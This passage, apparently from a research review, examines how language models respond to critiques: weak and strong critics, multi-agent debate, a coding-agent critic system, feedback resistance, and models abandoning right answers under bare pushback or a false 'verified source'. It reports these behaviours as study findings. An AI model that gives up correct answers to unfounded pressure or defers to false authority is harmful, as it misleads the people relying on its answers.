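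But the debates also gave the models a lot of extra work. The models discussed the characters one at a time and produced a new solution to the whole puzzle after each discussion. Without a comparison to a model that went through the same steps alone, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the exchange of arguments.

To test whether good arguments were responsible, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the agents' reasoning. Agents that followed highly rated reasoning ended up correct more than 90% of the time, while the rate for those that did not was usually below 55%. This is consistent with sound arguments persuading the agents. However, DeepSeek-R1 had the correct solution when rating the reasoning, and its instructions took account of whether the agent behaved correctly. It may therefore have rated some arguments highly because they led to the right answer.

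### Telling persuasion from chance

Reitich's programming test involved no criticism, but it shows how an experiment can separate a weaker model's influence from other causes. Llama 3.2 broke far more working programs when it revised with Mistral's helper material than when it revised alone, so chance and the instruction to revise can't explain all the broken programs. Pressure from being outnumbered can't explain the rest, because there was only one helper.

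That still doesn't show which aspect of the helper material caused the harm. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) uses a design that could help. It gives a model counterarguments of four strengths, from weak to very strong, and asks for a revised answer after each one. If the model changes its answer more often after stronger arguments, the request to revise can't be the only cause, since it is made every time. Pushback with no argument would be a useful further comparison.

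A model may change its answer after reading an argument for reasons other than the argument's merits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) presented each debate to model judges in two orders, with the argument for the correct statement either first or second, and found that the order determined whether the debate helped or harmed some judges. One group of Gemma judges fell from 65.7% accuracy before the debate to 30.5% afterwards, averaged over both orders. That is well below chance, so the judges can't merely have become less certain and started guessing.

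The choice of baseline matters too. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared labels from a single model with labels from a debating panel on three datasets. Where the two differed, the panel was right in 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of cases. Several of the differences between single model and panel changed direction when the experiment used a different single model, so these figures alone don't show that debate did little good on two of the datasets and harm on the third.

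### Rescues and regressions in coding agents

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested actual criticism, with more recent models and longer tasks. In the Opera system, a critic watches a coding agent work and sends it notes. Each note describes one problem, cites evidence, proposes a correction and sets a criterion for when the problem is solved. The critic can also let the agent carry on, which it did at most reviews.

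The solvers were Qwen3.5-9B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The default critic was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model stronger than all four solvers. The net effect was positive. The results below are for Qwen3.8-27B, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Tasks | Without critic | With Opera | Net gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 65.9% | 73.8% | about 7 |
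| SWE-Bench Pro (sample) | 100 | 75.3% | 79.3% | 4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 32.4% | 41.3% | about 10 |

These net gains hide losses. Mei and colleagues looked at runs in which the solver received at least one note. They counted a rescue when it solved a task that it had never solved without the critic, and a regression when it failed a task that it had always solved without the critic. Stronger solvers had higher rates of both. Weaker solvers rarely regressed, but notes rescued them less often. (One can't subtract one rate from the other to find the net effect, because each is a share of a different set of tasks.)

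Some of the regressions would have happened anyway. A solver with an 80% chance of completing a task on any run has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row, which would make the task look like one it always solves. It would still have a 20% chance of failing on the next run, with or without a critic. Some rescues would also have happened anyway, since a solver with a 20% chance of success can fail three times and then succeed.

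Mei and colleagues compared different runs of the same tasks. A good critic sends notes when the work is going badly, so the runs that received notes may already have been more likely to fail. A fairer test would copy a run when the critic sends a note, then continue one copy with the note and the other without it.

Opera tentatively explains the pattern by suggesting that stronger models act on feedback more readily, which increases the effect of both useful and unnecessary notes. Its stronger solvers acted on notes almost immediately and resolved most of the problems the notes described. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, a debate study, similarly found that a weaker peer raised recovery and corruption almost equally.

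Readiness to act is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-9B edited its code after a note about as often as Muse Glimmer did, but it resolved only about half of its notes about misread requirements and faulty logic, while Muse Glimmer eventually resolved most of its problems. A weak solver may be rescued less often because it can't carry out good advice. It may also regress less because the only tasks it always solves are easy ones, where an unnecessary note is unlikely to make it fail.

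Opera had a single critic and allowed only one open note at a time, so pressure from several critics or notes at once can't explain the regressions. The instruction to revise might explain them. Every note asked the solver to work a correction into its plan, and a note that arrived when the solver was about to finish made it keep working instead. Opera didn't include a condition in which the solver was told at the same points to review its work but was given no diagnosis.

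### Opera's checks on mistaken notes

Opera checks notes before the solver sees them, because even a strong critic can misread unfinished work. In a separate call, the critic model examines whether the evidence supports the note's diagnosis and whether its correction is necessary. It can accept or reject the note but not rewrite it. Before a note is closed, a second audit checks whether the solver has fixed the problem.

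When Mei and colleagues removed both audits, Qwen3.8-27B's gain from criticism fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 points on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro it fell from 4 points to 3, which is well within the variation between runs. They suggest that the audits had been blocking harmful notes. The smaller gains are indirect evidence that Qwen3.8-27B would have followed some of those notes and done worse as a result, although part of the loss may have come from the critic closing notes too early.

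Mei and colleagues tested no critic weaker than its solver. The critics were GPT-5.6 Sol, a Claude model and each solver itself. On DeepSWE, self-criticism added 6.2 points for both Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the two tests where Qwen3.5-9B solved anything, self-criticism added at most 2.7 points, while criticism from GPT-5.6 Sol added at least 12.4.

Self-critics' notes also needed much more filtering, and only a third reached the solver. Simple rules stopped nearly half of those proposed before the audit, most often because the critic had raised a new problem while an earlier note was still open. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B proposed notes on its own work at more than twice the rate of the Claude critic.

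A critic weaker than its solver might need even more filtering, but Opera's audit would be less able to provide it because the audit uses the same model as the critic. If a weak critic made an error about the solver's work, the same model would have to detect it. The regressions in Opera occurred with a stronger critic and with these checks in place, so they may understate the harm a weaker critic could do to the same solvers.

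## How often do stronger models dismiss correct criticism?

Stronger models act on much of the correct criticism they receive, but they sometimes keep a wrong answer through repeated rounds of it. How often they dismiss correct criticism from a weaker critic is still unknown. A solver that keeps a wrong answer may not have dismissed correct criticism, because a weak critic's critiques are often invalid. In tests by Cupiał and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B never solved 27% of the Omni-MATH problems with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B as its critic. Gemma may have dismissed correct criticism on some of those problems, but on others Qwen may have misdiagnosed the mistake.

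Researchers who study how often models dismiss correct criticism usually give the critic the right answer, so that most of its critiques should be valid. But the critic is then no longer weak, because it knows something about the task that the solver doesn't.

### Ten rounds with a critic that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran Claude both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. The nine tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and long multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback and the tested model tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt.

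GPT-4.1 mini was always given the correct answer, and on five of the nine tests it was also given a worked solution. It was instructed to explain the error without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if the feedback still contained it. Jiang and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini as more capable than the solvers, and in their internal tests its feedback was about as good as Claude 3.7's. They don't report how well it solves the tasks on its own, so it may have been weaker than the Claude solvers at the tasks themselves.

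Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call target accuracy, the score an ideal solver would get by making full use of the feedback. The best solvers finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the target on AIME 2024, or roughly five to seven of the 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

The solvers did use some of the feedback. In a control condition, they were told only that their answer was wrong. The three Llama solvers scored 27 to 33 points higher on AIME with full feedback than in this control, and 7 to 13 points higher on GPQA.

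The clearest sign of dismissal comes from the control. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crosses off each rejected option must reach the right one by its fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick had ten rounds and a list of its rejected answers, but its final accuracy was about 86%. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern on other multiple-choice tests, where solvers kept returning to one or two options that had already failed. The difficulty of the critique can't explain this, because it is easy to understand "your answer was incorrect" and pick another letter.

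### Four reasons why an answer stays wrong

Failures on harder tasks are more ambiguous. After a valid critique, the solver may not understand the objection, may not treat it as correct when revising, may accept it but be unable to carry out the correction, or may switch to another wrong answer. Only the second is dismissal in the strict sense. All four lower the recovery rate equally, so an experiment needs more than that rate to tell them apart.

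| Why the answer is still wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The solver did not understand the critique | It can't restate the objection or find the step in question |
| It did not believe the critique | It restates the objection correctly but repeats its answer, even when an alternative is easy to find |
| It could not carry out the correction | It succeeds once the critique supplies the corrected step |
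| It switched to another wrong answer | A log of its answers shows a different one in each round |

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the Claude solvers never got right. It labeled most of these failures "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver had not incorporated clear and accurate feedback.

| Test | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
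|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample. But the percentages for each label are shares of the failures that remained, which can be very few. For example, the GPQA figure for extended thinking is consistent with seven remaining failures, one of them attributed to faulty feedback.

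"Resistance" could also cover any of the four reasons. One label available to o4-mini was for problems beyond the solver's knowledge, but the published results don't include that category. Jiang and colleagues don't explain where they counted those cases, so some of the cases counted as resistance may be ones where the solver didn't know enough to solve the problem.

Inability is the likeliest explanation in one of their multiplication tests, in which the solver had to treat ordinary-looking numbers as base 16. The feedback supplied the partial products and hid only the final summation, yet no solver exceeded 20% after ten rounds. On the same kind of problem in ordinary arithmetic, both Claude solvers came close to 100%. Inability may also be common on TriviaQA, where a hint can't help much if the solver never learned the fact. (A critique can also simply demand more than a given solver can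 do.)

Jiang and colleagues asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback. In more than 95% of replies, the solver claimed to understand it, and in more than 96% it expressed willingness to update. This is weak evidence, since models tend to answer yes to such questions. Asking the solver to restate the objection in its own words would be a better test.

A fifth possibility is that the model copies its earlier answer from the prompt, which can look like disbelief of the criticism. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so the models were mainly copying the old text.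 Jiang and colleagues' prompts contained every earlier wrong answer, which may also have encouraged copying, although their solvers were much larger.

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) also suggests that prompt layout matters. Models solving logic-grid puzzles received feedback on every incorrect cell, and they corrected their solutions faster when the feedback was edited into their previous answer than when it arrived as a new message. If models failed to correct errors mainly because they disbelieved the feedback, its placement should make little difference.

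Finally, the solver may be right. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples of resistance is a question from the MMLU test about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, and chose it again after the feedback steered it towards another cereal. Histories of the Green Revolution often begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong. Bad answer keys probably don't explain most of the failures, though, because the solvers would then tend to fail on the same questions. Of the 55 MMLU questions that at least one of the three Llama solvers got wrong, only 11 were missed by all three.

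### Confidence, familiarity and difficulty

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's resistance to criticism and its familiarity with the subject. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, they used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appeared in Llama 3.3's training data. Page views did not predict how much the model improved.

Difficulty didn't explain resistance either. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication, though it could hardly do either task at first, starting at about 1% on one and 2% on the other.

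Confidence did predict resistance. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped matching answers and calculated their semantic entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. They measured improvement as (final accuracy − initial accuracy)/(1 − initial accuracy). This equals the recovery rate here, because solvers revised only wrong answers. The recovery rate was close to zero where entropy was lowest and rose to between 40% and 80% where it was higher.

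This fits the idea that confident solvers discount their critics' feedback, but there are other explanations. A solver whose answers vary will try more of them over ten rounds, and may reach the right one without using the feedback. Jiang and colleagues also took their samples with the feedback already in the prompt. A solver that repeats its wrong answer despite the feedback therefore counts as confident, so the measure partly captures the behavior it is meant to explain. When they measured confidence by the probability of the words in the solver's first answer, that measure predicted improvement poorly.

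If repetition is the problem, forcing solvers to vary their answers should help. Raising the temperature by 0.15 in each round made little difference. In a second test, the two Llama 4 solvers generated 25 answers per round, and the procedure picked one at random from those that had not already failed. Accuracy rose more but still fell short of the target.

On multiple-choice questions, this remedy eliminated rejected options for the solver. If all 25 of the solver's answers in a round repeated rejected options, it picked one of them anyway. A solver could only keep failing on a four-option question if this happened in most rounds.

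### Newer solvers and more explicit feedback

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. The critic again saw privileged information, such as the solution, but the researchers found that it gave the solution away in only 0.3% of the cases they checked. All the solvers improved over several rounds on four sets of hard problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but still left many problems unsolved. So the plateau isn't limited to the models Jiang and colleagues used.

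Klissarov and colleagues also found that models without special training tended to repeat their initial answers. After Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained to use feedback on other mathematics problems, it nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the tests. Some of its earlier failures could therefore be corrected with training.

By contrast, most large models corrected their answers when the feedback spelled out what was missing. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist of about ten requirements for each of 1,000 problems and told solvers which requirements their answers had missed. By the fifth attempt, Claude Opus 4.1's score had risen by 79.7 points to 98.4%, and most other large models were above 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. Revision alone can't explain the large models' gains, since Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by just 1.8 points when it had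 to find its own faults.

Telling a model which requirement it missed can come close to telling it what to add, whereas Jiang and colleagues' critic had to withhold the answer. The near-perfect scores suggest that large models rarely reject an explicit correction that they are able to make. But Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the models would also follow false requirements, so the scores don't show that the models judged the corrections to be sound.

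### Ignoring feedback or not needing it

A solver may also gain little from valid criticism because it would have found the mistake anyway. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program or deleting an essential detail. A large solver, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised the altered answers once with feedback that explained how to fix the error and once without feedback.

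| Solver | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points | 61% |

The large model's raw gain from feedback was much smaller mostly because it had fewer errors to fix, so the gain understates how much it used the feedback. Its error rate before feedback was only 13.7%, and feedback removed about two-thirds of those errors, a slightly larger share than for the small model. (Elsewhere Don-Yehiya and colleagues report 49.2% and 80.8% for the small model, which gives almost the same share.)

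In this experiment, the large model left 4.4% of the errors in place after feedback, and the small one left 22.1%. These figures are upper limits on how often each model dismissed the feedback, because they include errors left in place for any reason.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then made the feedback less informative, which helps to distinguish dismissing criticism from being unable to act on it. For the large model, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 6.3 when the feedback only described the problem, and to 3.4 when it only stated that there was one. For the small model, the corresponding gains were 31.6, 16.7 and 10.3 points. Both models therefore responded even when told only that there was a problem, but they often needed more detail to correct it.

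The feedback came from Gemini 3 Flash, which was never weaker than the solver and had planted the errors itself, so it had exact information about what was wrong. The solvers had not made these errors themselves. A solver may be less likely to give up an answer that its own reasoning keeps producing, so dismissal could be more common in an ordinary exchange.

The way researchers score revisions can make accepted criticism look like dismissal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where the large model fixed the error with feedback but not without it, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. A study that relied on such preferences would miss much of the feedback's benefit.

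### Unchanged opinions are not dismissals

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) reports that after debates among groups of two or three models, members still held their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. This makes the models appear extremely resistant to changing their choices. They included three versions of GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines.

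But the 50 questions came from surveys of political and social opinion and had no correct answers, so these figures can't measure how often members dismissed correct criticism. Members also had little to dismiss in many debates, because they strongly agreed with most of the messages they received.

To address the second problem, Qian secretly instructed some members to oppose the message they were answering. Members who received these objections changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates, so disagreement alone had little effect on their choices.

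Qian also asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its own earlier statement on a seven-point scale, after either the peer's objection or neutral filler of about the same length. The forced objections lowered its average rating from 6.76 to 5.54, but the probability of its chosen option fell by only 2.5 points. Qwen had evidently processed the objections, even though it kept its conclusion. The same comparison on questions with right answers could help show whether a solver that doesn't act on a valid critique has understood it.

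Qian's results are another reason to distrust models' own reports that they accept a criticism. In debates between models from different developers, models that strongly agreed with a peer's objection changed their chosen option in only 11 of 20 cases. Some of these objections may have been to a model's reasons rather than its choice, so keeping the option was not necessarily inconsistent.

### Does dismissal grow with solver strength?

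The available evidence mostly suggests that stronger solvers make better use of valid criticism. In tests by Klissarov and colleagues, larger Gemini models tended to do better over several rounds, and GPT-5 pulled ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro even where they started at nearly the same accuracy. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 with extended reasoning improved most with feedback and solved up to 68% of a set of planning puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B solved none. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well when simply prompted again from where it had stopped, so feedback was not always the reason for improvement.

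*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models only whether their answers were right or wrong. The strongest models made real corrections, while the weaker ones benefited mainly because the verdict kept them from changing right answers to wrong ones.

None of these comparisons separates willingness to accept criticism from the ability to use it. A stronger solver is better at carrying out corrections, so its recovery rate could rise even if it disbelieved valid critiques more often. More frequent disbelief is plausible if stronger solvers are also more confident in their remaining errors, since confidence is linked to resistance. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Klissarov and colleagues measured disbelief separately across solvers of different strengths.

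Weaker critics complicate the question further, because a solver has good reason to discount a critic that is often wrong. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* measured how models respond to correct peers, but in debates rather than after critiques. In the experiments on dismissal, the critics had the solution, the answer key or knowledge of the planted error. None of those experiments measured how often a stronger solver rejects valid critiques that a weaker critic wrote without such help.

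## Do models respond to what a critique says, or to its tone and source?

Models respond to a critique's content, tone and source, and a bare statement that they are wrong can sway them more than a reasoned objection. This matters for weak critics because they can call an answer incorrect as easily as strong critics can.

The critic's reputation probably played no part in the main weak-critic experiments. As Jin and colleagues describe the revision step, nothing in it indicates to the solver that a smaller model wrote the critique. If Phi-4 discounted some of Phi-4-mini's critiques, the reason must lie in the text. (Phi-4 might still have inferred weakness from clumsy writing, and calling a text a critique already implies that the answer has a fault.)

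Debate prompts usually label which answer is the model's own and which is a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *When Identity Skews Debate* that even these minimal labels bias models regardless of content, and that models defer to a peer far more often than they cling to their own answer.

### Verified sources and confident users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with and without a note endorsing a wrong answer. The note read, "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]." Seven of the models switched to the wrong answer on 45% to 88% of the questions they got right without the note. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unaffected.

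In another version, the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. Most of the models followed the verified source more often than the user, although OLMo-2 followed both about equally. The strength of the wording mattered too. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the cause in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations over prompts with a wrong source note and subtracted the average over prompts without one. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction v. They removed it from an activation h by computing

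h′ = h − (h·v)v,

which deletes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest. They built a second direction from the user's claims in the same way, and used a third, for the model's general assistant persona, as a control. The table shows how removing the source or user direction changed agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with wrong source | Agreement with wrong user |
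|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user or source direction mainly affected the corresponding kind of endorsement. The effects overlapped more in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. Removing the assistant direction changed none of these figures by more than 2.7 points, but it had a large effect in OLMo-2, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion about that model.

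A stricter test left the prompt unchanged and shifted the models' activations from the pattern for a source towards the pattern for a user. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two in the same three models. The claim had not changed, so the models were responding at least partly to who seemed to be making it.

But the notes differed from critiques because they gave an answer without reasons and came with the question, so the models never had to give up an answer they had already written. Trusting a verified source is usually sensible, and the models had no independent evidence that the note was false. A label might matter less when it comes with an argument that the solver can check.

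### Has anyone labelled a critic as weaker or stronger?

No published experiment seems to have given a solver the same critique twice, labelled once as a weaker model's work and once as a stronger model's. The closest study is *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which attributed the same advice to friends, human experts or other language models. The models tested gave more weight to advice attributed to human experts than to advice attributed to other models, but the study didn't distinguish between weaker and stronger models as sources.

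*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that models yield more to peers with greater "perceived expertise". However, the experimenters varied expertise by changing the peer models themselves. A Qwen2.5 7B model did worse when 14B models replaced its 7B adversaries, but this may be because the larger models wrote better arguments, not because they seemed more expert. If argument quality also determines how models respond to critics, a weak critic's mistaken critiques will do less harm than a strong critic's because they are less convincing.

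Different models may also react differently to the same label. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested how models responded when an external reviewer, a peer or the chief financial officer challenged their estimates in audit cases. The pattern of responses did not follow model size or reasoning effort. Three GPT-6 models behaved alike, while Claude Opus differed from Claude Sonnet and Haiku.

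### Disagreement without an argument

A critic may also object without giving any reason. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They tested it after each of three training stages, and its first-answer accuracy rose from 28.7% to 38.9% and then 41.6%. They sent a second message after every first answer, right or wrong. Each cell below gives the results for the three stages in order.

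| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 5.7% / 3.2% / 3.6% | 1.3% / 1.1% / 1.8% |
| There may be an issue | 10.6% / 7.8% / 11.7% | 2.8% / 2.9% / 3.9% |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 26.6% / 19.9% / 30.1% | 5.2% / 5.6% / 5.8% |
| It is incorrect | 31.0% / 21.5% / 32.3% | 6.3% / 6.0% / 6.4% |
| None (a fresh attempt instead) | 41.8% / 28.0% / 25.1% | 17.2% / 17.7% / 17.4% |

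The neutral request, a control for the effect of a second pass, shows that revision alone caused few of the losses. Telling the model that it was wrong made it abandon 22% to 32% of its right answers and correct only about 6% of its wrong ones. Attributing the verdict to an evaluator had no more effect than stating it directly.

After the last stage, the model lost fewer right answers when it made a fresh attempt than when it was told "incorrect", and it corrected nearly three times as many wrong ones. This suggests that the model wasn't simply solving the problem again when it got that message. It could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, which may have made the answer harder to check or defend.

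Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore this feedback, because it contains no information about the reaction. That depends on how reliable the objector is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being wrong after an objection = odds before × t/f,

where t is the share of wrong answers the critic objects to and f is the share of right answers it objects to. Here the messages went to right and wrong answers alike, so t/f was 1 and the model should have ignored them, but it had no way of knowing that. It would have been sensible to defer to an evaluator with an answer key. With a weak critic, the ratio may be low. If a solver is right 90% of the time and its critic objects to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, an objection raises the chance of error only from 10% to about 18%. An accurate label for the critic could therefore be useful to the solver.

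In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) pushed back on models' answers to trivia questions with four messages that differed in style. None of the messages offered another answer or a reason. The table shows how often each model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Pushback | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt | 49.7% | 37.8% |
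| Claim of expertise | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| Emotional appeal | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| Other people disagree | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| All four | 41.8% | 43.1% |

The same pushback led Qwen to correct 12.5% of its wrong answers and Llama to correct 14.0%, though each figure comes from only 34 questions. At those rates, pushback would raise accuracy only for a solver that initially got less than about a quarter of its answers right.

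Tone mattered, but its effect depended on the model. Simple doubt was significantly more effective than an emotional appeal on Qwen and significantly less effective on Llama. A claim of expertise was no more effective than simple doubt on either model, in contrast to the strong effect of verified sources. One possible reason is that the verified source supplied a specific answer to adopt, while the claimed expert only rejected the model's answer. Aamir and Bin Adil did not test a neutral request to review the answer, so some answers might have changed even without any disagreement.

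### Telling a model it is wrong, or telling it why

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) compared the question "Are you sure?" with a critique of the model's reasoning. Its scenarios tempt a model to mistake correlation for causation. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its wrong answers after the question and 90.5% after the critique. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% and 77.6%, respectively. The other four models corrected at least 89.8% of their wrong answers after the question alone.

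This looks like a large effect of content, but the critique came from the benchmark's own explanation, and the prompt also told the model that its answer was incorrect. Because the scenarios call for a yes or no, knowing that the first answer was wrong is almost enough to identify the right one.

A later test separated the critique from the verdict. GPT-4o wrote critiques from the scenario and the solver's reasoning, without seeing the correct answer. Each cell below gives the share of wrong answers that were corrected, then the share of right answers that became wrong.

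| Message | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% / 6.1% | 93.8% / 0% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% / 30.6% | 84.5% / 30.0% |
| Causal critique, no verdict | 55.9% / 0% | 93.1% / 0% |
| Non-causal critique, no verdict | 34.5% / 0% | 92.1% / 0% |
| Causal critique and "incorrect" | 84.7% / 10.2% | 91.4% / 27.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo responded mainly to the verdict. Without it, the model corrected barely more answers with the causal critique than when asked "Are you sure?". Content also mattered, since the model corrected far fewer answers with a similarly rich critique that avoided causal concepts. Adding the causal critique to the verdict also cut the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 30.6% to 10.2%. GPT-5.2 corrected about as many answers when asked "Are you sure?" as with either critique.

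Each solver received critiques without a verdict on about 49 right answers, and neither changed any of them to a wrong one. That is encouraging, but GPT-4o may have found little to object to in right answers. The result would be more informative if those critiques had alleged errors.

A critique's content is more likely to matter when the critic knows something the solver doesn't. On one benchmark in *Seq@K* (2026), telling a model only that its attempt had failed led it to fix about as many unmet requirements as an independent retry did. Critiques written without the grading rubric, as a weak critic's usually would be, did no better, but critiques written with it led the model to fix many more.

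### Are stronger models more vulnerable to bare disagreement?

Chang and Geng claim that models become steadily more vulnerable to the question "Are you sure?" as they become more capable. In their first test, which used only 20 right answers per model, GPT-5.2 gave up four (20%), GPT-4 Turbo gave up one (5%), and four other models gave up none. With so few answers, GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, and even its difference from a model that gave up none could be chance (p ≈ 0.11 on Fisher's exact test).

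The accuracy ranking also doesn't fit the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model on these scenarios, at 98.5% compared with 96.3% for GPT-5.2, and it gave up none of its 20 answers.

The later test doesn't support the claim either. This time GPT-5.2 gave up none of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", and both solvers gave up about 30% of theirs when told "incorrect". But this test has its own problems. GPT-5.2 got about 99% of the scenarios wrong, up from 3.7% two months earlier with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suggest that the model behind the interface may have changed, and warn against comparing rates across the two runs. That error rate would also leave GPT-5.2 with only 10 to 15 right answers in the new run, so it isn't clear where the roughly 49 used in the test came from.

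Their larger experiment suggests the opposite. They gave five models an authoritative but wrong causal claim on 1,000 scenarios each. GPT-3.5, the least accurate at the start, lost the most accuracy (8.8 points), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate, lost the least (4.0 points). The other three models' losses did not exactly follow the order of their starting accuracy. When Chang and Geng compared authoritative with polite critiques, GPT-3.5 gave 16 fewer right answers after the authoritative ones, while GPT-4o gave the same number after both.

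The chemistry model's tendency to abandon right answers when told it was wrong didn't rise steadily with capability either. After the second training stage, the model was more accurate than after the first but abandoned fewer right answers. It abandoned more again after the third stage, which suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the accuracy it produces.

### Acceptance or mere reaction?

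To credit a revision to a critique's content, an experimenter needs to know how often the solver changes its answer on a second pass without a critique, and how often it does so after an objection that gives no reasons. The experimenter needs to measure these rates separately for right and wrong first answers, because a solver is probably less sure of its wrong answers and so more likely to change them whatever the critique says.

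Suppose a solver changes 80% of its wrong answers after valid critiques and 45% of its right answers after mistaken ones, a selectivity of 35 points. If a bare objection makes it change 50% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, only 15 of those 35 points come from what the critiques said. The content of the mistaken critiques also persuaded it to change another 15% of its right answers.

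This comparison works only if the valid and mistaken critiques match in length, tone and whether they declare the answer wrong. A critique written for a different answer would be a useful extra control. To isolate the effect of the source, the experimenter can randomly vary the label on the same text, with options including "weaker model", "stronger model" and no label.

The questions should have more than two possible answers, so that a critic's verdict doesn't reveal the right one. Scoring should distinguish corrections from switches to another wrong answer and from retractions. In the test by Aamir and Bin Adil, Llama withdrew a right answer without settling on another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. A program that only searched the reply for the right answer would have missed many losses, because a model can mention that answer while rejecting it. Samples of 20 are far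 too small. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between corruption rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 right answers in each condition.

Even then, a model may change its answer without accepting the critique. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that when models gave in to a majority, their activations still represented the premise behind their original answer. A follow-up question about the disputed step could help show whether the model accepted the critique. For example, if a solver changes a digit in a sum because a critic claims it dropped a carry, the experimenter could ask it to add the previous column and say what carries over.

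## Do critics trained with one solver help stronger solvers?

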